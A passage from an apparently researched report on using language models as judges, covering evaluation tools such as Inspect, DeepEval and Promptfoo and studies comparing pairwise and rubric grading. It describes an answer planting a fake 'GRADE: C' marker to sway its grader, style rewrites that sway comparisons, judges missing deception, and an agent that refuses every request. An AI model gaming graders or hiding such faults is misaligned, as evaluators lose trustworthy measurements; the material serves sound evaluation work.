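|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.692 | 0.620 | 0.579 | 0.003 |
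| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.219 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.693 | 0.703 | 0.441 | – |

An evaluator who used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 would conclude that Google's system was better than OpenAI's. For the same answers and criteria, Gemini 3 Flash's scores don't show which system is better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put OpenAI's slightly ahead. Self-preference doesn't explain the difference between the two newer judges. Gemini 3 Flash gave all three systems higher scores than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but the increase was larger for OpenAI's system than for Google's.

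The two newer judges agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts, for a kappa of 0.53. They put the three systems in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions, while random orderings would match on about 11. There were no human labels, so the experiment can't show which judge was right. Grading everything cost about $112 with Claude and $18 with Gemini.

### CHARM-100 and the effect of each setting

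The results on criterion types in the discussion of rubrics come from CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so a judge's score measures agreement with another model. The conversations mix strengths and faults by design, such as a false statement in natural, friendly language. A second round of labelling, covering half of the conversations, agreed with the first at an average kappa of 0.69, but at only 0.51 on response length.

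Gemini 3 Flash was much too lenient. It rated 64 responses "very helpful", compared with 20 in the reference labels, even though Autorubric had shuffled the options. It also chose "not applicable" too often. For one criterion it did so 16 times, and the labels supported only six of those choices. Under Autorubric's default rule, each of the other ten removed a criterion that should have counted.

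Rao and Callison-Burch then changed the settings one at a time for three judges, using 80 of the conversations. The starting configuration had shuffled options and three graded examples per criterion. The first row of the table shows how often each judge matched the reference label exactly, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

| Setting | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
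|---|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| No shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| No graded examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Three or five votes from the same judge | +0.9 to +1.1 | −4.1 to −2.0 | +2.1 to +5.4 |
| No mitigations | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

No single mitigation helped all three judges. Removing all the mitigations lowered every judge's accuracy slightly. Each configuration ran once, and one percentage point is about five verdicts, so many of these differences could be chance. Llama's figures are even less informative, because its kappa was about zero in the starting configuration.

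The choice of judge mattered far more than any setting. A majority vote of all three judges reached 57.1%, below the 60.4% Gemini reached alone. This fits the earlier evidence that weaker judges can outvote a strong one.

These experiments also used code from March 2026 or earlier. Autorubric's documentation now describes version 1.5.3, which has different prompts, and Rao and Callison-Burch didn't repeat the experiments with it. More than 400 automated tests check that the current version does its calculations correctly, but they can't show whether the judge's verdicts are right.

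### Revising instructions with a judge's feedback

Rao and Callison-Burch also used Autorubric's explanations to improve a one-line instruction for writing peer reviews. A model rewrote the instruction based on the explanations for the failed criteria, and Llama 3.1 8B used the revised version to review ten papers. The average rubric score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for an expert's instructions. When a different judge graded new reviews, those written with the revised instruction scored 0.74 and those written with the expert's scored 0.78.

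Even with the revised instructions, 40–60% of Llama's reviews contained invented details. The rubric penalised this, but gains on other criteria outweighed the penalty, so a developer who looked only at the total score could have missed the problem.

### Inspect, Petri and Bloom

Inspect's standard judge reads the question, the answer and a criterion, explains its reasoning, and ends with C for correct or I for incorrect. Users can also allow partial credit, which counts as 0.5. If they don't name a judge, the model under test grades its own answers. This is convenient for a quick trial but risks self-preference, so Inspect has a setting that stops the run with an error when no judge is named.

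When several judges vote, Inspect requires more than half of the whole panel to give the same grade. With three judges, two Cs (correct) and an unreadable reply produce a C, but one C, one I (incorrect) and an unreadable reply produce no score. An older rule, still available, takes the most common grade, so the order of the judges in the list could decide a tie between C and I.

Inspect also guards against answers written to influence their own grade. For example, an answer might include a fake end-of-answer marker followed by "GRADE: C". Inspect adds a random code to the real markers after the model has written its answer, so the model can't copy it. The parser also uses only the last grade in the judge's reply, in case the judge repeats the fake one while reasoning.

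The random code makes every prompt unique, so the cache no longer saves money, and grading the same answers again may give slightly different results. Grades can also vary because Inspect leaves the judge at its provider's default temperature, which is often 1. UK AISI recommends a temperature of 0, where the model allows it, and several runs to see how much the grades vary. The guide gives no figures for how well the defences work or how often the standard judge agrees with people.

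Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from Anthropic, use a judge as the last stage of a longer process. Petri works much like the behavioral audit described at the start, and its judge scores the transcripts on traits such as deception. Bloom generates and runs scenarios to test for a single behavior that the user describes, and its judge scores how strongly each transcript shows that behavior.

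A low deception score from such a tool can mean that the model was honest, that the scenario gave it no reason to deceive, or that the judge missed the deception. People have to label some of the same transcripts to find out how often the judge misses deception.

### DeepEval, MLflow and Ragas

DeepEval is a testing library for developers. Its most flexible metric is a version of G-Eval, the method from Liu and colleagues that averages a judge's possible scores. The user describes a criterion in ordinary language. The judge, GPT-5.4 by default, writes evaluation steps and scores the answer, and DeepEval converts the score to a 0–1 scale. If the user gives only the criterion, the judge writes new steps for every run, which makes the scores less consistent, so DeepEval's developers recommend saving a good set of steps and reusing it.

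In DeepEval, an answer passes if it scores at least 0.5, unless the user picks another threshold. That default doesn't suit every rubric. In one of the library's own examples, scores from 3 to 6 out of 10 all mean "Mostly correct", so one mostly correct answer can pass and another can fail.

Confident AI, which develops DeepEval, describes the library's G-Eval metric as having "human-like accuracy". The evidence it presents is the original G-Eval study by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rated news summaries. That study is weak evidence of how accurately GPT-5.4 applies a criterion the user has just written. Confident AI also says that the metric's scores vary by only ±0.02 over ten or more runs. Even if this holds for most criteria, it is evidence only that the scores are repeatable.

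For pairwise comparison, DeepEval's *Arena G-Eval* describes a metric that hides the models' names, randomises the order of the answers and returns a winner without a score. Random order evens out position bias only over many comparisons, and it doesn't reduce length bias, because it doesn't change how long the answers are. DeepEval's developers nevertheless say that this design stops the judge from favouring the first answer or the longer one.

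MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine learning projects, can run DeepEval's metrics as well as its own judges, so the same metric can appear in reports under either library's name. In Databricks' examples, the user picks a DeepEval metric, a threshold and a judge model. Readers need to know the judge model and settings to compare results.

Ragas specialises in evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its faithfulness metric splits an answer into separate claims and has a judge check each one against the documents. If the documents support four of five claims, the score is 0.8. The score measures whether the answer follows its sources, so a claim copied from an inaccurate document still counts as faithful.

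### OpenAI's graders and Promptfoo

OpenAI's graders include exact text matching, similarity measures such as BLEU, and model judges that return a score or a label. For fine-tuning, users can also combine several graders with a formula. OpenAI advises users to check that a judge's scores put answers in the same order as experts' rankings.

These graders are no longer a good basis for a new evaluation. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI announced the end of its Evals platform in June 2026, made existing evaluations read-only on October 31 and scheduled the shutdown for November 30. In its guide to migrating to Promptfoo, OpenAI (2026) explains how to rebuild each evaluation by hand and recommends validating any rebuilt judge before relying on it. Even a copied prompt can give different results if the new software uses another model or parses the reply differently.

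Promptfoo is a command-line tool that uses a configuration file to list the prompts, models, test cases and checks. OpenAI has agreed to buy the company that develops it. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the company's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, say the software will remain open source.

Promptfoo can score an answer against a rubric, run its own version of G-Eval, pick the best of several answers and combine several judges' votes. Its guide recommends starting with one clear pass/fail criterion and testing the judge on labelled examples before letting it block a software release. The guide also warns users to treat the answer being judged as untrusted text, for the same reason Inspect marks its fields.

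### Rubric evaluators from Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft expanded the rubric evaluators in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, in November 2026. Quality rubrics use either ratings from 1 to 5, with optional weights, or a checklist in which every applicable item must pass. Under a checklist, a restaurant's booking agent would fail for accepting a party of ten when the limit is eight, even if it was polite.

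Safety rubrics, which are still in preview, give separate verdicts on whether the agent did something forbidden and whether it failed to do something allowed. An agent that refuses every request would pass the first check and fail the second, but a combined score could hide that failure.

Task-level rubrics, also in preview, apply to a single test case. For example, if a human reviewer notes that an agent's reply about refunds left out the 30-day deadline, the developer can turn that note into criteria and check whether the next version makes the same mistake.

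According to Microsoft, Foundry can also write a rubric automatically from the agent's instructions or reference documents, preferably together with records of real conversations. A rubric based only on the instructions will probably miss any requirement the developer forgot to include. Microsoft describes the evaluators as transparent and repeatable, but neither quality shows that their verdicts match people's.

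Amazon's Nova rubric judge, a model trained for judging, generates new criteria for each prompt and pair of answers. It gives the criteria weights that add up to 1 and scores both answers on each criterion. It then picks a winner, declares a tie, or marks both answers as bad.

Amazon counts wins from the judge's overall verdict and provides the weighted scores only as extra information, so the answer with the higher score could still lose. In one of Amazon's examples, the judge gives an answer about photosynthesis 2 out of 5 for completeness, 3 for clarity and 4 for accuracy, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Amazon converts the scores from 1–5 to 0–1, which gives 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.425, but the example output shows 0.225. The output also records two wins for the other answer, so 0.225 may be an average of two judgments, only one of which appears in full.

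Amazon reports that its new judge scored 0.76 on JudgeBench, up from 0.51 for the previous version, and 0.90 on RewardBench, up from 0.88. These figures are better evidence than a general claim of accuracy, but Amazon tested its own product. It also describes two ways of measuring agreement and doesn't say which it used for these figures. One shows the judge the answers in a single order, and the other, which is stricter, requires the right verdict in both orders.

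### Features compared

The table lists the features that developers document for these judges. Users can often add a feature marked with a dash by writing their own code.

| Tool | Formats | Order of answers | Panels | Use of human labels | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Pointwise | Not relevant (shuffles options) | Majority, weighted, unanimous or any vote | Examples in the prompt, agreement statistics | Bootstrap confidence intervals |
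| Inspect | Pointwise | Not relevant | Majority or most common grade | – | Standard error |
| DeepEval | Pointwise, pairwise | Random | – | – | – |
| Promptfoo | Pointwise, best of several | – | Voting | Advice to test on labelled examples | – |
| OpenAI's graders (closing) | Pointwise | Not relevant | Formula, for fine-tuning only | Advice to test on expert grades | – |
| Microsoft Foundry rubrics | Pointwise | Not relevant | – | Task-level criteria from reviewers' notes | – |
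| Amazon Nova rubric judge | Pairwise | Training rewards consistency across orders | – | Training on human preferences | Score margin |

The figures in the last column measure different things. Inspect's standard error estimates how much a score might change with a different sample of questions, while Autorubric's intervals can show how precisely the evaluator has measured the judge's agreement with people. Neither corrects a model's score for the judge's mistakes.

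### Keeping the same judge

Scores from different dates are comparable only if the judge stays the same, and some defaults make it easy to change the judge by accident. If the user doesn't name a judge, Promptfoo picks one based on which providers' credentials it finds, so two colleagues with the same configuration file but different accounts could get different judges. According to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, Google's hosted metrics use their latest version unless the user specifies an older one, and the judge in most of them has changed from a Gemini 2.5 model to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

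Naming a hosted model solves the problem only until the provider removes it. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-4.1, the judge in HealthBench, from its standard API on January 14, 2027. Evaluators testing newer models will then need a replacement judge, and some of the difference from older scores may come from that change. They can estimate how much by having both judges grade the same sample of answers before GPT-4.1 is removed.

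## Whether comparison or rubric scoring tracks quality better

Some evaluation tools compare answers and others score them against criteria, and the choice can change which answer or model comes out ahead. Experiments support arguments for both methods. Supporters of comparison argue that experts recognise good work more reliably than they can describe it, so a rubric leaves out part of what matters. Supporters of scoring reply that a judge comparing two answers reacts to any difference between them, relevant or not.

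### Why the question is hard to settle

Testing which method tracks quality better requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on either one. Yang and colleagues, who built *JudgmentBench* to compare the two directly, point out that complex work has no such measure, because each method itself defines quality. Under a rubric, the better legal memo is the one that earns more points, while under comparison it is the one that experts prefer. If the two methods disagree about a memo, their results can't show which method is wrong.

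Some researchers therefore check how often raters agree with one another, but raters can agree because the same surface features impress them all. Others look for a real-world outcome, such as whether a legal brief won its case, but the facts or the law can decide a case regardless of the brief's quality. Yang and colleagues instead deliberately produced answers of differing quality, then tested which method ranked them in the intended order.

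### The JudgmentBench experiment

The study, from May 2026, uses 30 tasks from a private benchmark belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks resemble work at large law firms, such as outlining a reply brief or drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. The rubrics have between 2 and 26 criteria and deduct points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

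Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of the answer to each task at each of three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). Its prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and asked for all six at the same level. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the resulting differences realistic for the work of law firm associates.

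The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of 10 years of experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in three pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
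| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level answer was preferred or got the higher score, with tied scores counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task, using a Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubric. They then correlated the resulting order of the three levels with the intended order.

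Pooling comparisons makes a modest advantage look large. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. The correlation of 0.908 therefore describes lawyers' pooled judgments, not a single comparison, which is right only two times in three.

Rubric scores don't benefit from pooling in the same way. Averaging more of them brings the ranking closer to the order the rubric tends to produce, which may not be the intended one. Pooled rubric scores put the excellent level above the intermediate level on 57% of tasks, only slightly better than chance, while pooled comparisons did so on 97%.

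Most criteria did not separate the quality levels. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers from different levels earned on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one earned more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. Supporters of pairwise comparison would say that the rubrics missed depth and nuance, but it may also be that the answers contained much the same required content and the prompt mainly changed how fully they discussed it.

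The intended order is also open to question. Apart from the lawyer's review, the evidence that the levels differed in quality came from GPT-5.4, which preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels in 69 and 67 of 100 pairs. That check was a pairwise comparison, one of the two methods being compared. The most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years of practice, agreed least with the intended order. They chose the higher-level answer in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or less, although these groups had only seven and three members.

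### How much of the preference was for length

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. To separate the effects of level and length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer was unchanged, but Claude had rewritten the other answer to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter before. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

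The researchers then assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Half the difference between the two win rates gives an L of 13.3 percentage points, and their average minus 50 gives a Q of 7.0. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

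Some of this may not be bias. A longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, so the extra words in the new versions may have added useful analysis. The lawyers also did not simply choose the longer answer, since always doing so would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the original comparisons.

Even so, the estimate considerably weakens the case for comparison. The model implies that the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time at equal length, not far above the rubric's 54.2%. The two figures come from different samples, however. Length may also affect rubric scores, but the follow-up tested the lengthened answers only in comparisons.

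### The same tasks with model judges

Yang and colleagues also gave the tasks to eight model judges. All eight had a higher win rate with comparison than with the rubric. The table shows five of them.

| Judge | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

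When comparing answers, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. It may have been better at recognising quality, but a preference for long answers would produce the same result, and the follow-up on length tested only lawyers.

With the rubric, four of these five judges scored below 50%, so they tended to give the lower-level answer the higher score. For GPT-5.4, the cause was the penalties:

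| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Better answers earned more points but also lost more, probably in part because longer answers contain more to object to. Averaged over the three pairs of levels, GPT-5.4's pooled rubric scores put two levels in the intended order 37% of the time with deductions and 71% without them, the same rate as its comparisons. For this judge, the pooled advantage of comparison therefore depended on the rubric's deductions. If the longer answers did contain more invented or irrelevant material, the deductions were justified and the intended order was wrong.

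The lawyers' results barely changed when Yang and colleagues removed the penalties, so the penalties don't explain those results. They also checked whether comparison did well only because the prompts raised all six qualities together. When GPT-5.4 judged answers that were strong in some respects and weak in others, the gap remained, with win rates of 58% for comparison and 45% for the rubric.

### Style changes that mislead comparisons

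*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether style alone can change a judge's verdict. A judge first chose between two answers from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the content unchanged, including any factual errors. The judge then chose again. The researchers repeated the procedure with the judge scoring each answer separately from 1 to 7.

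Across four judges, the preference changed in about 35% of cases with comparison and 9% with scoring. The three styles had almost identical effects.

In another experiment, the answers had to follow formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. In some pairs, both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style. Judges gave both answers the same mark in 85–93% of these pairs when scoring them. When comparing them, the judges declared a tie in only 2–7%, although ties were allowed.

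Ignoring style helps only if the judge still notices real faults. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with pairs in which one answer broke one, two or three of the instructions. Before any change of style, the judge usually picked the better answer with either method. When the faulty answer was made to sound more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while scoring remained about as accurate.

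The researchers also showed how a developer could exploit this weakness. They ranked the six models in MT-Bench, then rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a more assertive style. Those models rose sharply in the ranking under comparison and moved less under scoring. But the original ranking under scoring was implausible, because it placed GPT-4, the most capable of the six, among the low-ranked models.

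The 35% figure measures changes from the judge's own earlier preference, so it isn't an error rate either. The earlier preference may have been wrong, and people might reasonably prefer some of the rewrites. All four judges were open models from 2024, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 2.5, so the experiment doesn't show how current judges would behave. Larger judges weren't consistently more resistant than smaller ones.

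### Unstable verdicts and hidden differences

Verdicts can also change when the answers stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. On eight of the 29 tasks, the share was above 20% for each judge. The judges also scored every answer 50 times, and the average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

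Yagubyan concludes that comparison often produces a winner when the judge's own scores are almost the same. But the pairs were chosen to be close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and verdicts can be expected to vary when answers are nearly equal. The order of the answers was random, so any position bias also appeared as instability. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

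Single scores were no better at separating these answers. Their margin of error was about ±1.2 points, several times the average gap. The study also tested only two small judges from one company, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

Answers with similar scores can also differ in quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this for best-of-n selection, where a judge picks one of several answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores from an existing dataset.

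The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall figure partly reflects the judge's ability to detect that some prompts received better answers than others, which doesn't help it choose between four answers to one prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied.

Landesberg expresses the result as the share of the possible gain that a judge recovers. If a random pick is worth 0.70 on average, the best answer 0.90 and the judge's pick 0.75, the judge recovers 0.05 of a possible 0.20, or 25%. Picking answers by GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0%.

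Comparison did much better when there were only two answers to choose from. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of these pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier for both methods. The 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally, although their reference scores differed, are more informative. Comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time when it chose a winner, so the judge could distinguish many answers it had scored equally. Tied or nearly tied scores are therefore poor evidence that two answers are equally good.

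With four answers, the results were mixed. In a small test that compared every pair, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% of the possible gain with comparison and 79.8% with scores, while GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3% and 26.2%. Comparison also used about twice as many tokens. The test used only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1 mini. In the main test, GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0%, which suggests that the small test's results depend heavily on the sample or set-up. An exploratory analysis of the main dataset favoured comparison, by 51.3% to 20.7%, but it had verdicts for only some of the pairs.

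A better judge may matter more than the format. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% with scores alone, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered 18.6%.

### Rubrics for long outputs

One might expect rubrics to help most with long documents, where a judge can easily overlook something. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on outputs averaging 9,250 tokens, or about 7,000 words in English. They took expert judgments from six datasets and ran each judge with and without a rubric. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight judge configurations and leaves out one dataset, in which the judge only had to check whether a final answer was correct.

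| Material | Format | No rubric | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | Scores | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| Research reports, original layout | Scores | 41.8% | 47.9% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | Ranking | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| Scientific surveys, content | Ranking | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Creative writing | Pairs | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Medical reviews, insight | Pairs | 51.6% | 47.6% |

For the scientific surveys, rubrics made judgments of structure more accurate and judgments of content less accurate. They also made judgments of insight in medical reviews slightly less accurate. This fits the view that criteria capture organisation more easily than depth, but the rubrics for content may have been worse.

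The large gain on plain-text research reports may come partly from fewer ties. A judge that considers several criteria may give finer scores, and a tie counted as an error unless the experts had also tied the two reports. Each dataset also kept its own format, so the study doesn't test scoring against pairwise comparison on the same outputs.

Irrelevant features influenced judges in both formats. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of two outputs, between 11% and 79% of pairs received contradictory verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. Apparent thoroughness could also inflate scores. Qwen3-Max gave 9.26 to a report of about 12,000 tokens that discussed chemistry software at length but spent only a few sentences on the user's problem. The human score was 5.87. Tripathi and colleagues found that scoring resisted the influence of style in short answers, but that doesn't make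 it reliable for long ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies varied and what they counted as correct.

| Study | Difference between the answers | Standard | Alternative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Intended quality, and with it length | Intended order | Detailed rubric |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Style, in some tests with broken instructions | Judge's earlier preference, or a program | One overall score |
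| Yagubyan | Small, since the pairs were close by design | Judge's own majority verdict | One overall score |
| Landesberg | Variation between models and prompts | Reference scores | One overall score |

JudgmentBench tests whether a method detects differences in quality, while the main distractor experiment tests whether it ignores irrelevant ones. Seeing two answers side by side makes every difference easier to notice, so a judge comparing them can detect more of the differences in quality but can also be swayed more by irrelevant ones. The lawyers' results are consistent with this, because their comparisons recovered the intended order well but changed sharply when the lengths were reversed.

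The studies also used different kinds of scoring. The lawyers checked for specific content, while the judges in the other experiments gave a single score. Therefore, neither the poor result for Harvey's rubrics nor the stability of single scores is evidence about the other method. Style could affect rubric scores even less than single scores, since a criterion such as "mentions the filing deadline" doesn't depend on tone, but the distractor experiments didn't test rubrics.

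For now, the choice depends partly on which error is more harmful. Comparison is the better candidate when answers are close in quality and their writers have no reason to please the judge. Comparison's sensitivity to style is a more serious problem when developers can train a model to please the judge. In that case, comparison should at least be tested on pairs where the weaker answer is longer or more confident.

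### Comparing answers criterion by criterion

The two methods can be combined. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, present OpenRS, in which a judge compares two answers on one criterion at a time. The judge first lists the important differences between the answers. It then writes weighted criteria for that pair, following a fixed set of general principles, and rates the first answer against the second on each criterion from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). A program combines the ratings:

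$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k and v_k is its rating. Suppose memo A is slightly better than memo B on citation accuracy (weight 5, rating 1), much worse on the client's risks (weight 3, rating −2) and equal on clarity (weight 2, rating 0). The result is (5 − 6 + 0)/10 = −0.1, a narrow win for B, because its advantage on risks outweighs A's on citations. OpenRS judges each pair in both orders and records a tie if the two results conflict. It can also use programs to check requirements such as word limits.

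Jia and colleagues compared versions of the system that used the same principles and the same judge, Qwen3 235B. The last column is the average over four benchmarks.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese human preferences | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| Without listing the differences first | 88.9% | 80.6% | 87.5% |
| Scoring each answer separately | 86.1% | 76.2% | 86.1% |
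| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2% | 75.5% | – |

The full system beat separate scoring by 3.3 points on average. But writing the criteria before seeing the answers reduced accuracy to about that of separate scoring. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing criteria that fit the pair rather than from comparison itself.

On RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style by including pairs where the better answer is shorter or has less formatting, the full system scored 93.0% and separate scoring 91.1%. Comparison with explicit criteria did at least as well as scoring on this benchmark, but the result doesn't show how OpenRS would handle the rewrites that Tripathi and colleagues used.

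Like other rubrics written for a single pair, OpenRS's criteria can't serve as a fixed standard. A judge that writes its criteria after reading both answers could also choose ones that justify its first impression.

Yang and colleagues suggest a simpler combination, in which people or models read a rubric and then compare two answers without adding up points. This would remind them of the required content and still let them weigh qualities the rubric leaves out.

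### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would vary substance and style separately and apply every method to the same answers. Researchers could take a competent legal memo and make a second version that omits one important argument. They could then rewrite both in a longer, more confident style without adding content. Lawyers who take no further part would confirm that the missing argument matters and that the rewrites add nothing useful. Other lawyers and several model judges would compare the four versions, score them against a rubric and give each a single overall score, with the same budget of time or tokens for each method.

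The most informative pair would be the plain, complete memo and the polished, incomplete one. A method that tracks quality should prefer the complete memo, and should rate that memo about equal to a polished rewrite of it. The length follow-up in JudgmentBench used similar pairs but only one method. Tripathi and colleagues used two methods, but their test of substance covered only formatting instructions, and they did not use a detailed rubric.

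The people writing the rubric would have to finish it without knowing which argument would be removed. Otherwise they could guarantee that the rubric succeeds by including a criterion for that argument, or that it fails by omitting one. The experiment should also cover many tasks, with several rubrics for each, because a single bad rubric is weak evidence about rubric scoring in general.

Even then, the result would apply only to faults that researchers can introduce deliberately. Supporters of comparison say rubrics miss persuasiveness and strategic judgment, which are hard to remove from a memo without changing much else. For those qualities, researchers could instead measure a later outcome, such as how much a senior lawyer has to revise each memo before sending it to a client.

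## How accurately and impartially judges apply criteria

Clear criteria, such as "mentions the filing deadline", should make judging reliable because they leave the judge little to decide. Recent experiments partly support this. The best judges check single criteria about as accurately as people do, but they make more mistakes on long agent logs and on students' mathematics. Some are also more lenient towards their own answers than towards other models' answers.

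### Checking one criterion at a time

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 cases. In each case, the judge reads one long output and decides whether it meets one criterion. 1,615 cases use research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 use logs of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. The researchers dropped about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given.

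Two groups of people labelled every case separately. They agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50, averaged over four categories of criteria.

| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of the two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |
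| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judge matched the human average on research reports and came within about a point of it on coding logs. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because any label the two human groups agreed on became the gold label, even if it was wrong. On coding logs, however, the two groups' scores were far apart, and the hired annotators, whom the researchers had picked with a pilot test, scored more than five points above every judge.

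*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that design software specifications, found similar agreement between model judges and people. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of 852 verdicts (kappa 0.75), and a single model verdict agreed with a reviewer's 89.9% of the time (kappa 0.74). On the 763 verdicts where the reviewers agreed, the majority vote of nine model judgments matched theirs 95.8% of the time.

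Both studies used ordinary outputs. People can also manipulate judges deliberately, so these figures may not hold for answers written to deceive one.

### Typical mistakes

Peng and colleagues read through the leading judges' errors and found two common kinds. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as enough. One criterion required an agent to read a file before editing it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed an agent that hadn't, on the grounds that the agent had just created the file. In other cases, a judge added its own requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

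A judge can also replace a criterion with its own idea of good behaviour. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, because the user had written in English.

No judge was strict or lenient everywhere. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding logs, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but it tended to accept near misses in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did roughly the reverse. To correct for a judge's leniency, an evaluator therefore has to measure it on the task in question.

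The three leading judges also made fairly different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all the errors either judge made, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would overlap by about 4% by chance. The leading judges' mistakes are therefore related, but a mixed panel may help more here than in the inference tests where nine judges amounted to about two independent votes. Peng and colleagues didn't try mixed panels.

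### Prompt wording, batching and repeated votes

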